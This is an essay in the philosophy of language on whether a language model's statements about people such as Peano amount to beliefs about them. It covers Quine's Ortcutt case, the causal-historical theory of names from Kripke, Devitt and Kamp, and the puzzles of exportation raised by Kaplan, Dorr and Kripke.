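# De re belief in language models: names, causal chains and when a belief report can be exported

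## Beliefs about particular things, and why language models raise the question

A *de re* belief is a belief about a particular thing, as when someone believes of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano that he was Italian. Philosophers contrast it with *de dicto* belief, the belief that a certain sentence or proposition is true, which need not be about any particular thing. The sentence "The model believes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" can report either. It may mean that the model takes the words "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" to express a truth, so that it answers yes when a user asks and repeats the claim in an essay. Or it may mean that the model believes of Peano himself that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The claim is false either way, since Kurt Gödel proved it, but the model is wrong about Peano only if it has the *de re* belief.

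The contrast is easier to see in a sentence without a name. The American philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), used "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". This can mean that Ralph believes there are spies, or that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. In logical notation the two differ in where the quantifier "there is an x" (∃x) stands:

- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)
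- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

The upper line is true of most people, while the lower line is true only of someone who has a suspect. The same distinction applies to wanting. A man who wants a sloop may want a particular boat, or he may want only what Quine calls "relief from slooplessness". Crawford (2008), in a paper also called *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, points out that the two readings report different kinds of mental state, and that adding "but no particular one" forces the general reading in ordinary English.

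Recanati (2000), in *Relational Belief Reports*, offers a test for whether a belief is about a particular thing. A belief passes if there is some object x such that the belief is true if and only if x is a certain way. The belief that Quine was a student of Carnap passes for both Quine and Carnap. The belief that there are spies fails because any spy would make it true. The belief that the winner, whoever that is, will be rich also fails. Suppose a language model associated the name "Peano" only with the description "whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Its belief that this person was a logician would be true because of Gödel, and its truth would not depend on Peano.

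### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

Quine's best-known case introduces another distinction, between two ways of reporting a belief. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes he is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a gray-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. The two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, but Ralph doesn't know this. When asked about Ortcutt by name, Ralph sincerely says that Ortcutt is not a spy.

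It seems right to say that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy but does not believe, at least in those words, that the man at the beach is a spy. Logic normally allows a speaker to swap two terms for the same thing. If Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, and Istanbul is Constantinople, then Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. But swapping the two descriptions of Ortcutt turns a true report of Ralph's beliefs into a false one. A belief report is *opaque* when such a swap can change its truth, and *transparent* when it cannot.

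The same words often allow both readings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but does not know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. Most people hear the report "Lois believes that Clark can fly" as opaque and reject it. Someone who knows that Clark is Superman may still hear it as transparent and insist that Lois believes this of Clark, though she wouldn't put it that way.

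Quine solved this by giving the two kinds of report different logical forms. "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" relates Ralph to a proposition, and replacing the name inside that proposition with another name for the same man can make a true report false. "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy" relates Ralph, the property of being a spy, and Ortcutt himself. Here the name stands outside the clause that gives what Ralph thinks, so any other name for Ortcutt could replace it without affecting the report's truth. Moving a name from the inner position to the outer one is called *exportation*. In the story, the first report is false and the second is true. Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is *not* a spy, because of the sighting at the beach, but Quine declined to infer that Ralph believes a contradiction, namely that Ortcutt both is and is not a spy.

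Ralph is not being irrational either. Devitt (1990), in *On Removing Puzzles About Belief Ascription*, describes him as storing two separate sets of mental sentences, one with an element tied to the brown hat and the other with an element tied to the beach. Nothing in Ralph's head connects the two sets.

Philosophers disagree over whether an opaque report still concerns the man. Quine thought that it does not, because the "that" closes off its clause and so the report affirms no relation between Ralph and anyone. Devitt disagrees, and his example is persuasive. His department has several Bruces. He says "Tom believes that Bruce is a philosopher", meaning a new arrival Tom has never heard of. Tom does say "Bruce is a philosopher", but he means one of the others. The report gets Tom's words right, and everything those words would lead him to do, but it is still false because Tom's belief is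 about a different Bruce. Recanati reaches a similar view from the logic of names. He takes the opaque report "Ralph believes that Cicero denounced Catiline" to mean that Ralph believes this *of Cicero, thought of as "Cicero"*. On that reading, the name both picks out the man and indicates how Ralph thinks of him.

If Devitt and Recanati are right, the sentence about the model and Peano is true only if the model has a belief about Peano, even when it is read as opaque. A speaker who wants to claim only that the model accepts certain words should instead say that the model holds true the sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic".

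The usual vocabulary obscures this. Many writers call the transparent construal of a report "de re" and the opaque construal "de dicto". Devitt objects to that habit, and objects even more to using the same labels indiscriminately for beliefs and for reports of them, which is easy to do. Aloni, in *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic*, considers "Ralph believes that the president of Russia is bald", where Ralph wrongly thinks that Yeltsin is president when Putin is. The report is about Yeltsin if the description is Ralph's, and about Putin if it is the reporter's. Aloni uses "de re" and "de dicto" for the readings of such reports, and soon afterwards for beliefs as well.

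The terms *de re* and *de dicto* are best kept for beliefs, and *opaque* and *transparent* for reports, because either kind of belief can be reported in either way. "Ralph believes that a certain cabinet member is a spy" reports a *de re* belief, since it is about a particular person, but the report is opaque because it also conveys that Ralph thinks of that person as a cabinet member. Recanati gives an example of a *de dicto* belief reported transparently. James believes that the shortest oculist is shorter than the shortest spy, though he has no particular oculist in mind and knows only the word "eye-doctor", so "oculist" is the reporter's word. Recanati thinks Quine later gave up on both distinctions because he had merged them.

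### What a language model is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Its developers start from a very large collection of writing, most of it by people, that includes encyclopedias, books, articles and websites. They split the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so a rare surname such as "Peano" may become two or three tokens. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next would have been a little more likely. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text fluently. If it trains on text alone, it receives Peano's name among other words, but never a photograph of him.

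Developers then train the model further on feedback. People compare or grade its answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. Automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs, can also provide the feedback. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025) describes the aim as aligning the responses with values such as helpfulness and honesty. When someone supplies a prompt, the system picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Many products also connect the model to tools. For example, the model produces a search query, and other software runs it and adds the results to the text that the model is continuing. The name "Peano" in an answer may therefore trace back to thousands of training documents, the user's question, or a web page that the software just fetched.

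### The word, the believer and the belief

The false sentence about Peano comes from Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the sentence, and a logic student, Luke, who sends it in a text message. Only Luke has said anything about Peano, and what he said is false. Is a model that prints the sentence more like Luke or the ants?

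They ask whether the model's word refers to Peano, and set aside whether the model itself refers to him. It is easy to confuse the question about the word with two others, whether the model has beliefs at all and whether any belief it has is about Peano. With Luke there is little reason to separate these two questions from the one about his word, since the answer to all three is yes.

Something without beliefs or desires can produce words that refer, even if an *agent* may need beliefs and desires to refer. Suppose someone records the sentence "Peano was Italian" and later plays it back in an empty room. The name that comes out of the loudspeaker still refers to Peano, though the machine believes nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give a similar example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* A page from a biography of Shakespeare flies into a broken photocopier,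 which accidentally makes copies of it. They argue that the word "Shakespeare" on those copies refers to the poet because of its causal connection to what the biographer wrote.

Unlike a copier, a parrot plausibly has beliefs, for instance that there is seed in the bowl. Suppose its owner teaches it to say "Peano was Italian". If a copied inscription can refer, a copied sound presumably can too. But nobody would say the parrot has an opinion about Peano's nationality. It has beliefs and says a name that refers to Peano, but none of its beliefs is about him.

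Readers who doubt that a parrot's noises are words can consider a person instead. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch reports an example from Mitchell Green, who imagines uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with a feel for its grammar but no idea what it means. On Green's account, "mbwa" still refers to dogs when he utters it. Green presumably has many beliefs about dogs, but he isn't expressing any of them. Koch objects that the speaker must at least intend the sounds to belong to Swahili, so the example would not carry over to a system without intentions. Koch may be right, but a speaker could still use a word that refers to dogs without expressing a belief about them.

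These examples block an inference, but they are not evidence that a language model resembles a parrot in other ways. The University of Reading's *Can language models like Chat GPT use words meaningfully* cites findings that models, unlike parrots, store linguistic information that their training text never states outright, including parts of speech and whether two expressions refer to the same object. Still, reference without belief is a serious position. Koch argues that names in a model's output do refer, while assuming throughout that current models have no mental states, at least in the sense in which people do.

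Others reject that assumption. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses *inflationism* for views that ascribe minds to language models and *deflationism* for views that refuse to. It examines two strategies for debunking inflationism and finds neither decisive, largely because both tend to presuppose what the inflationist denies. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's various outputs fit together as if they came from a single underlying state of belief. Early models did poorly, but highly capable ones were coherent enough for talk of beliefs to predict their behaviour well. The paper grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

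Even if the sceptic is wrong and capable models do have beliefs, it would not follow that any of those beliefs is about Peano. Devitt's Tom would utter the same sentence whichever Bruce he had heard of. Similarly, a model that had picked up the name "Peano" from documents about some other man could be just as coherent, and its answers just as easy to predict. The difference would be in where the name came from, which, on the causal-historical theory of names, determines what the name refers to.

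## How a name reaches its bearer: the causal-historical theory

Until about 1970, most philosophers would have asked what a speaker knew about Peano, not where the speaker got the name "Peano". On the *description theory*, which has its roots in remarks by Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, speakers associate a name with a description, and the name refers to whatever fits it. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, explains how John Searle and Peter Strawson loosened this in the 1950s by replacing the single description with a cluster. The name then refers to whatever satisfies enough of the cluster, and the speaker can be wrong about the rest. On both versions, a speaker can refer to a man who died long ago because the speaker knows something that is true only of him.

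Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970, that most speakers know nothing that singles out the bearer of a name they use. Most people who have heard of Cicero could say only that he was a famous Roman orator, and Rome had several. Someone might describe Richard Feynman as "a physicist or something", which fits Murray Gell-Mann equally well, yet the speaker still refers to Feynman when using his name. Other people seem to do better, but their descriptions are often circular. They say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity and, when asked what that theory is, answer that it is Einstein's.

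Other speakers have a description that picks out the wrong person. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers that bear his name. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano said so in a footnote that everyone ignored. If so, these people are saying something false about Peano when they say "Peano discovered the axioms". The description theory wrongly implies that they are referring to Dedekind and that their sentence is trivially true.

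Kripke also invented a case in which Gödel stole his famous proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. Critics have mostly attacked that story. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, regrets this, because the everyday cases give the argument more support and require no fiction. He knows of no philosopher who rejects the verdicts on them. Rejecting them would mean holding that a great many names, as almost everyone uses them, fail to refer to the people they are supposed to name.

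Defenders of the description theory have looked for descriptions that even ignorant speakers possess. One candidate for "Gödel" is "the man to whom people attribute the incompleteness proof". Kripke replies that people can attribute the proof to Gödel only if they are already referring to him, so if everyone fixed the name's reference this way, nobody would have attributed the proof to anyone. A cleverer candidate, favoured by David Lewis among others, is "the thing that stands in relation R to my present use of this name", where R is whatever relation the rival causal theorists propose. Devitt objects that ordinary speakers would then have to know what R is, which even causal theorists have not fully worked out. Frank Jackson, who also defends the proposal, is not persuaded by this objection. Devitt's further objection is harder to answer. If the name does stand in R to its bearer, R already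 explains the reference, and the speaker's description of R adds nothing.

### Kripke's chain

On Kripke's alternative, other people connect the man in the street to Feynman. Parents name their baby in what Kripke calls an initial baptism. He allows that the namer may point to the thing being named or describe it. The parents talk about the child to their friends, other people meet him, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of this chain who overheard the name in the marketplace can use it to refer to Feynman, even if he has forgotten whom he heard it from.

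On Kripke's view, a speaker can refer to a name's bearer even if he is wrong about whom he got the name from. Suppose a man picked up "Cicero" from Smith, who used it for the orator, but now thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The man still refers to the orator, because the actual chain determines the reference, not his belief about it. Strawson had already suggested that one speaker's reference could rest on another's, but only through a description such as "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'", which here picks out the spy.

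Kripke adds the condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from (the *deferential intention*). In his example of someone who lacks this intention, Kripke himself hears the name "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit his pet aardvark. A causal chain does run from the emperor to Kripke's later uses of the name, since without the emperor he would never have heard it. But when he calls the aardvark, he is not referring to the emperor, and neither are the people who learn the aardvark's name from him.

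Kripke said that he was offering a better picture, not a theory, and he gave some cases that are difficult for it himself. The name "Santa Claus" may lead back to a real saint, but the children who use it today probably don't refer to him. In another case, a teacher tells his class that George Smith squared the circle. He has said the first name that came into his head, which happens to be his neighbour's. Kripke doubts that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour, though he isn't sure. If the teacher had told them something false about Newton, they would have acquired a false belief about Newton, even if they had never heard of him. The George Smith case suggests that a causal chain from a man to a name in someone's head may not be enough for a *de re* belief about that man.

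### Grounding, borrowing and the d-chain

Devitt heard an early version of these ideas in Kripke's classes at Harvard in 1967 and has been developing them into a theory since. Kripke had said little about how a baptism attaches a name to a thing. Devitt proposes that somebody focuses on the thing and perceives it, and this perception leads him to use the name for it. He calls such an event a *grounding* and the resulting relation between name and thing *designation*, to distinguish it from other kinds of reference.

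Grounding a name takes very little knowledge. Keith Donnellan, who attacked the description theory at about the same time as Kripke, imagined a child whose parents get her out of bed during a party and introduce her to a man called Tom. Later she says "Tom is a nice man". She could not describe Tom in a way that fits only him, and she might not recognise him, but she is talking about the man she met. Perception alone does not settle that a name belongs to a whole animal, though, because someone who looks at a kitten also sees its face and its fur. According to Raatikainen, Devitt and Kim Sterelny therefore accept that the namer must also have in mind some general category such as "animal".

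Grounding a name in a thing gives a person the ability to designate the thing with that name. The ability lasts after the thing is out of sight, and it causes the person's later uses of the name. Other people acquire the ability by hearing or reading the name. Devitt calls this *reference borrowing*. Bianchi (2020), in *Reference and Causal Chains*, quotes the definition from Devitt's 1981 book *Designation*, in which a designating-chain, or *d-chain*, consists of groundings, abilities to designate, and the communications that pass those abilities on or reinforce them.

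Kamp (2022) gives a short example in a footnote to *The links of causal chains*. Mozart's father surely took part in naming his son. In Devitt's terms, he grounded the name by using it for the baby in front of him, and could then use it to designate his son. Constanze, who later married the son, knew the father and heard him use the name. After Mozart's death she married von Nissen, who had never known Mozart. Von Nissen borrowed the name from her and wrote a biography of Mozart.

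Suppose a woman who has never come across Mozart's name reads that biography. She too acquires the ability to designate him by name. When she tells a friend that Mozart wrote operas, a d-chain runs back from her remark through her reading, von Nissen's writing and Constanze's conversations to a man looking at the baby Mozart. Even if she forgets the book, its author and nearly everything it said, she can still designate Mozart, because her ability with the name still has that history.

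### Many groundings, and the case of Madagascar

Constanze saw Mozart every day and called him by his name. Each time, she grounded the name again, so she did not have to rely on her father-in-law. Most names have many groundings of this kind, and so a network of causal chains connects them to their bearers. One chain would be enough for reference, and when all goes well the others lead to the same bearer.

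In 1973 Gareth Evans objected that a mistake can change what a name refers to, which any causal theory has to explain. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland and came to name the island because Marco Polo misunderstood it. *Proper name change* (1998) explains the difficulty. Polo thought he was following local usage, and a chain of communication connected him to the mainland. Another chain connects present speakers to Polo. Kripke's picture therefore seems to imply that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland, which it doesn't. Unlike the aardvark's owner, Polo meant to keep the old reference.

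Devitt's answer is that the pattern of groundings changed. A traveller who looks at the island and calls it "Madagascar" has made a mistake, and one such mistake does not change what the name refers to. But if more and more people use the name in sight of the island, and hardly anyone uses it in sight of the old region, the name will for a time not determinately refer to either place, and after that it will refer to the island. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) puts the decisive shift in the 16th century, at least two hundred years after Polo, which fits the view that a single error is not enough. It is vague exactly how many groundings are needed, but the name's reference was presumably vague too while it was changing. Michaelson (2022) defends another version of the causal theory designed to accommodate the case.

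Polo's mistake eventually moved a name to an island, but the common mistake about the axioms has not moved "Peano" to Dedekind. On Devitt's theory, this is because the people who made the mistake about the axioms were not looking at Dedekind when they said "Peano". They spread false information about Peano, and false information is not a grounding. *Madagascar revisited* explains the difference between the Madagascar and Gödel cases through the distinction between *de re* and *de dicto* beliefs and intentions. The idea is presumably that a sailor who sees the island believes of it that it is called Madagascar, whereas a student who credits Gödel with Schmidt's proof believes nothing of Schmidt.

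### What borrowing demands of the borrower

Kripke requires the deferential intention only once, when a person learns the name. Searle took him to require it at every use, so that someone who says "Mozart" must each time be thinking of whoever his source called by that name. Devitt regards this as a misreading and blames it for much of the later talk about speakers "deferring" to others. Requiring the intention at every use would bring back the problem with Strawson's proposal, because the woman who has forgotten the biography has no source in mind to defer to.

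Later accounts require less of the borrower, even when he first learns the name. In work from the 2000s that Raatikainen summarises, Devitt still treated borrowing as an intentional act. The borrower had to understand, for instance, that the sounds he heard were being used as a name, so rocks and worms could not borrow one. Raatikainen suspects that even this is too much. He tentatively holds that the hearer need only roughly understand how names work and not decide to use this one in a new way. In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt no longer requires the borrower to have any intentions or thoughts about the name. He describes borrowing as a largely unconscious process that occurs when someone hears a competent speaker use the name, and he leaves the details to psycholinguistics. This requirement would be easier for a machine to meet, though that does not show that any machine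 meets it.

Raatikainen's condition deals with the aardvark directly, without requiring an intention, because the owner decided to use the name in a new way. Devitt could say that the owner grounded "Napoleon" afresh in the animal in front of him, and that this grounding, rather than the ability he borrowed from people who were talking about the emperor, causes his later uses. If so, Kripke's example gives less reason to appeal to the intention than it first appears to. The George Smith case is harder, because the pupils neither decide anything nor see anyone. Perhaps the trouble there lies with the teacher, who may not have been exercising his ability to designate his neighbour when he said the first name that occurred to him.

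### What fixes reference on an occasion

In another of Kripke's examples, causal chains lead to two different people. Two speakers see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and agree that Jones is raking the leaves. One chain runs from their word "Jones" back through earlier uses to the naming of Jones. Another runs through their eyes to Smith. Kripke holds that the name refers to Jones, as it always does in their language, although in another sense the speakers have referred to Smith. Philosophers call the name's reference to Jones *semantic reference* and the speakers' reference to Smith *speaker's reference*.

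Donnellan did not draw this distinction. Bianchi and Bonanini (2014), in *Is there room for reference borrowing in Donnellan’s historical explanation theory?*, argue that on his view a name never borrows its reference from earlier uses. What the speaker has in mind fixes the reference anew each time, so "Jones" refers to Smith here. Several philosophers, including Jessica Pepp, have recently revived this approach. As Devitt presents her view, a use of a name is "targeted" when the speaker has a thing in mind independently of its having that name, for example because she is looking at it. Reading an unfamiliar name off a roll call is an untargeted use. Pepp considers two proposals about targeted uses. On the stronger, the name refers to the target, whatever the name's history. On the weaker, it refers to the target only if the target is also the name's established bearer.

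Devitt replies with the example of a journalist who watches General Westmoreland at his desk during the Vietnam War and remarks that Napoleon is inventing his body count. On the stronger proposal, "Napoleon" here refers to Westmoreland, and on the weaker it refers to nothing. Devitt thinks the irony is lost unless the name refers to the French emperor. A defender of Pepp might answer that the irony requires only that the name have an established bearer, not that this use refer to him. Devitt's other argument is stronger. Someone who has talked about a friend for years, mostly in his absence, now catches sight of him and says his name. The causal chains she already has explain why she uses that name. Seeing him adds one more grounding, but that seems to be no reason to think the name now refers in a new way.

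Devitt's own theory also gives thoughts a large role. He holds that a speaker designates a thing by expressing a thought grounded in it, and that a name gets its semantic reference from a convention of using the name to express such thoughts. Bianchi objects that this is closer to Donnellan's view than to Kripke's, in which speakers receive words that already have their reference. Devitt denies that his theory came from Donnellan, and says that his dissertation was nearly complete before he read Donnellan's paper on names. But he concedes in Reinikainen's *Interview with Michael Devitt on philosophy of language, Saul Kripke, and naturalism* that his first major article sometimes conflated speaker's reference with semantic reference.

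A name might get its reference from the speaker's thought or from earlier uses of the name. If reference comes from thought, it is puzzling how a use with no thought behind it could refer, but the puzzle disappears if reference comes from earlier uses. The arguments from ignorance and error do not decide between these views. Pepp, in *Neither Practice nor Epistemic Fix*, separates two claims that Frege and Russell held together: that names refer because speakers are thinking of things, and that thinking of a thing requires some means of identifying it. Kripke's ignorant speakers are a problem for the identification requirement, but they do not show that reference comes from something other than thought, since the man in the street may well be thinking of Feynman even if he cannot identify him.

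### Kamp's labelled representations

In Kamp's account of how names pass between speakers, everyone who has command of a name has an *entity representation* labelled with it, which is close to what other philosophers call a mental file. The representation can be part of beliefs and desires, which makes them about the thing it represents. It contains some descriptive information, such as that the thing is a person with this name, and a set of *anchors*, which record causal contact with the thing. Seeing the thing adds a perceptual anchor, and hearing or reading someone else's reference to it adds a *vicarious* one.

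Suppose Ann tells Ben she has reread a story by Gogol, and Ben has never heard of Gogol. Ben sets up a new representation labelled "Gogol". Its only anchor records Ann's remark, so it represents whoever she was referring to. If Ben had already had a representation of Gogol, he would have added the anchor to that one. Either way, a link would run from Ann's representation to Ben's. Texts create links as well. A student who first meets the name "Lavoisier" in a chemistry textbook forms a representation linked to the one its author relied on, even if she wants to read more before she uses the name herself.

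Kamp writes a link as a triple ⟨E, E′, t⟩, where E is the speaker's or author's representation, E′ the hearer's or reader's, and t the time at which the new anchor forms. All such links for one name and one bearer make up a network. A causal chain is a path through it:

⟨E₀, E₁, t₁⟩, ⟨E₁, E₂, t₂⟩, …, ⟨Eₙ₋₁, Eₙ, tₙ⟩

The chain explains a speaker's ability to use the name. The owner of E₀ took part in the baptism, Eₙ belongs to the speaker, and each link is later than the one before. For the reader of von Nissen's biography, n is 3.

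On Kamp's reading, Kripke's chains include only the occasions on which somebody first learns a name. Kamp adds a link every time anyone interprets the name, so an ordinary speaker is at the end of a great many chains, and Kamp sees little reason to disregard any of them. The extra links can also introduce confusion. If Ann mentions her friend Julia and Ben takes her to mean a different Julia whom he knows, he adds the anchor to his representation of that Julia, which then leads back to both women. This can't happen to someone hearing the name for the first time, because he has no other representation to confuse it with. When someone reads a name in print, the link runs from the author's representation to the reader's, so the page itself is not a link. By the same reasoning, a photocopier would not add a link by copying the page, and a machine would add one only if it had a labelled representation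 of its own.

### Names without a d-chain

Some names, called *descriptive names*, do not begin with a grounding. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for the man, whoever he was, who had committed a series of murders. Kripke's other example is Neptune, which the astronomer Leverrier may have named before anyone had seen it, as the planet causing certain irregularities in the orbits of others. People can borrow descriptive names without knowing the original description, but the borrowings still lead back to that description and not to anyone's perception of the bearer. A d-chain has to start from a grounding, so these names have no d-chain. In Devitt's terminology, they *denote* whatever fits the description but do not *designate* it.

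The bearer still affected the people who named it. The murderer left bodies for the police to find, and Neptune disturbed the orbits that Leverrier was studying. But the police had not perceived the man they were naming, and the name went to whoever fitted their description.

A descriptive name can become a designating one. Raatikainen points out that once people perceive the bearer, they can ground the name in it. Astronomers did this when they saw Neptune through a telescope and called it "Neptune". As far as anyone knows, nobody has grounded "Jack the Ripper" this way.

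## Exportation: when a name may leave the belief report

The London police believed that Jack the Ripper was a murderer. They had no suspect, so it would be odd to add that there was some man whom they believed to be a murderer. Yet the second claim seems to follow from the first, as long as Jack the Ripper existed. The inference is a case of exportation, which in general form runs:

1. S believes that α is F.
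2. α exists.
3. Therefore, α is such that S believes it to be F.

S stands for a believer, α for a name or description, and F for a property such as being a spy. Exportation is *unrestricted* if the inference is valid for every α.

Once α stands outside the words that give S's thought, any other name for the same thing can replace it. A reporter can also drop the name and conclude that there is something S believes to be F. For example, "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" leads to "Ortcutt is such that Ralph believes him to be a spy", and then to "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy". The last two reports leave out how Ralph thinks of the man.

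Quine assumed in 1956 that the inference is valid in general. David Kaplan, in *Quantifying In* (1968), showed how an analysis of belief reports could justify this. Suppose that believing is at bottom a relation to sentences, and define the transparent report in terms of it:

S believes x to be F if and only if ∃α (α denotes x ∧ S believes ⌜α is F⌝)

The corner brackets mark the sentence that results from replacing α with a name or description. Since "the man in the brown hat" denotes the man in the brown hat, exportation follows immediately. The definition also explains why Ralph does not believe a contradiction about Ortcutt. He accepts "is a spy" with one description of Ortcutt and "is not a spy" with another, but he does not accept both with the same description.

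### The shortest spy

Kaplan then showed that the definition is too broad. Suppose Ralph has never suspected anyone of anything but has some general opinions about spies.

1. Ralph believes that there are spies.
2. Ralph believes that there are finitely many of them, and that no two are the same height.
3. So Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
4. There is in fact exactly one shortest spy.
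5. So, by exportation from 3 and 4, the shortest spy is such that Ralph believes him to be a spy.
6. So there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

Line 6 was supposed to be true only of people who suspect someone in particular. Kaplan remarks that it was meant to state something of interest to the FBI. Ralph's belief that spies differ in height would hardly interest them.

Kaplan gives a version of the problem without the triviality of line 3 or Ralph's odd view about heights. In it, Ralph believes that all members of the American Communist Party are spies, though he knows none of them. The members are ordered by time and place of birth instead of height. No two people are born at exactly the same time and place, so one member comes first. Ralph's belief that the first member in this order is a spy is not trivial, and exportation still gives him a suspect.

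According to Burdick's *A notorious affair called exportation*, an argument from Jaakko Hintikka, which Robert Sleigh also pressed, persuaded Quine that he could not keep both exportation and a significant difference between lines 1 and 6, so he gave up exportation. Ernest Sosa kept it, arguing that line 6 is true but usually misleading to say. Tomasz Zyglewicz, in a chapter of Stalmaszczyk and Hinton (2022), *Philosophical Approaches to Language and Communication*, quotes a similar remark from Burdick: a man who claims to know something about the oldest spy, and when questioned reveals that the oldest spy is a spy, is a buffoon, but it isn't clear that he has misused the language.

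Most philosophers have looked for a restriction instead. Hintikka's was that the believer must know who or what the thing is. Aloni states the idea in the logic of possible worlds, where □ means "in every world compatible with what Ralph believes":

∃x (x = t ∧ □ x = t) → (□ F(t) → ∃x (x = t ∧ □ F(x)))

The term t is exportable if it picks out the same individual in the actual world and in every world that Ralph cannot rule out. "The shortest spy" fails because different people are the shortest spy in different worlds. The difficulty is to say what counts as knowing who someone is. In one obvious sense, Ralph does not know who the man in the brown hat is, yet Quine used that man as his example of someone Ralph suspects.

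### Kaplan's three conditions

Kaplan thought the definition failed because Ralph plays no part in the relation of denoting. English speakers all have roughly the same stock of descriptions, so the definition gives them all beliefs about the same people. For numbers there is an easy repair, which is to admit only numerals. The numeral "9" could not have denoted another number without a change in the language, whereas "the number of planets" could. People have no such names. Kaplan therefore looked for a different kind of intimacy between a name and a person, one that depends on the believer. A name or description α *represents* x to S if and only if:

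- α denotes x,
- α is a name *of* x for S, and
- α is sufficiently vivid.

S believes x to be F if and only if some α represents x to S and S believes ⌜α is F⌝.

Kaplan explains the conditions by comparing names with pictures. A photograph of one twin resembles both, but it is *of* the one who stood in front of the camera. Whom a picture is of depends on its causal history, which can include a long chain of copying. If witnesses describe a criminal to a police artist, the drawing is of the criminal even if it looks nothing like him. For names, denoting corresponds to resemblance, since it depends on whom the description fits. The causal condition depends instead on how the believer acquired the name and came to think that there was such a person.

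Vividness depends only on what is in the believer's mind. Kaplan considers all the images, names and partial descriptions that Ralph uses to think of someone, and asks whether this collection is rich enough that, if it fit a real person, we would say Ralph knew him. Ralph need not have seen the person or be able to recognise or find him. A scholar, for example, may be better acquainted with Julius Caesar than with the man next door.

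The shortest spy is a poor test of the separate conditions, because Ralph's description of him is neither vivid nor causally connected to him. We can isolate the causal condition by supposing that Ralph hallucinates a spy in great detail, down to the scar and the forged passport, and that by coincidence exactly one man in Lisbon fits the description. The description is vivid and denotes that man, but he had no part in producing it, so Ralph has no de re belief about him.

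Kaplan illustrates the vividness condition with Sherlock Holmes at the start of a case, after he has examined the victim. "The murderer" denotes the murderer, and on Kaplan's view it is also a name of him for Holmes, because the murderer caused what Holmes saw. Without the vividness condition, it would follow that there is someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer. That statement should lead to an arrest, but Holmes has established only that there was a murder. As the evidence accumulates, his description may become vivid enough to make the statement true.

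The denotation condition gives the least satisfactory result. Suppose Ralph has talked to his neighbour for twenty years, but his detailed conception of the neighbour includes the wrong birthplace. The conception is vivid and is of the neighbour, but strictly it fits nobody. Under this condition, Ralph would have no beliefs about a man he knows well. Kaplan admits that our most vivid names rarely meet it. He proposes cutting the conception down to its largest accurate core and asking whether that core is still vivid.

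That works for the neighbour, but it works less well for people who know Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms. Apart from that mistake, they have little more than his name and the idea that he was a mathematician, which is hardly vivid. They would then have no belief about Peano, whereas on Kripke's account they have a false one. Kaplan accepts this consequence and says that merely acquiring a name of someone does not put that person "in mind".

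It is also doubtful that a belief about a person requires any fixed degree of vividness. In *De Re A Priori Knowledge*, Dorr (2011) discusses Sosa's story about a prominent citizen of Metropolis who starts fires in disguise. The police recognise his work by its peculiarities and call him the Metropolis Pyromaniac. He assures his wife that nobody suspects him of setting any of the fires, and he seems to be right. The chief of police tells reporters that there is someone whom the detective suspects of setting the latest fire, and the chief seems to be right too. If one rule of exportation governed both conversations, the detective would have to suspect someone other than the citizen, but he doesn't.

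Dorr concludes that which descriptions can be exported depends on the context. He concedes that someone could keep a fixed rule and treat one of the two remarks as literally false but acceptable. That person would still need a theory of when such remarks are acceptable, and Dorr expects it to look much like his own. Kaplan might agree, since he says that what counts as vivid depends partly on one's interests, and that he cares less about a final analysis of exportation than about separating the notions involved.

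### Kripke's collapse argument

Sosa's defence of unrestricted exportation depended on its odd results being few and harmless. Kripke attacked that assumption in "Unrestricted Exportation and Some Morals for the Philosophy of Language" (2011). His argument uses Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, and any false belief that Ralph has, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

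1. Sydney is not the capital of Australia.
2. Ralph believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia.
3. Ralph believes that Philby is a spy.
4. So, from 2 and 3, Ralph believes that the thing that is Philby if Sydney is the capital, and the Eiffel Tower if it is not, is a spy.
5. From 1, the thing that fits this description is the Eiffel Tower.
6. So, by exportation from 4 and 5, Ralph believes of the Eiffel Tower that it is a spy.

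The same argument works for any object that Ralph can identify, not just the tower, and for any property that he ascribes to something, not just being a spy. Kripke adds that a thinker who meets quite minimal standards can identify arbitrary material objects, points in space and time, and numbers. So anyone with a single false belief would believe of practically everything that it is a spy, that it is blond, and so on. Nearly every report of this form would be true, and we would learn almost nothing about the believer from it.

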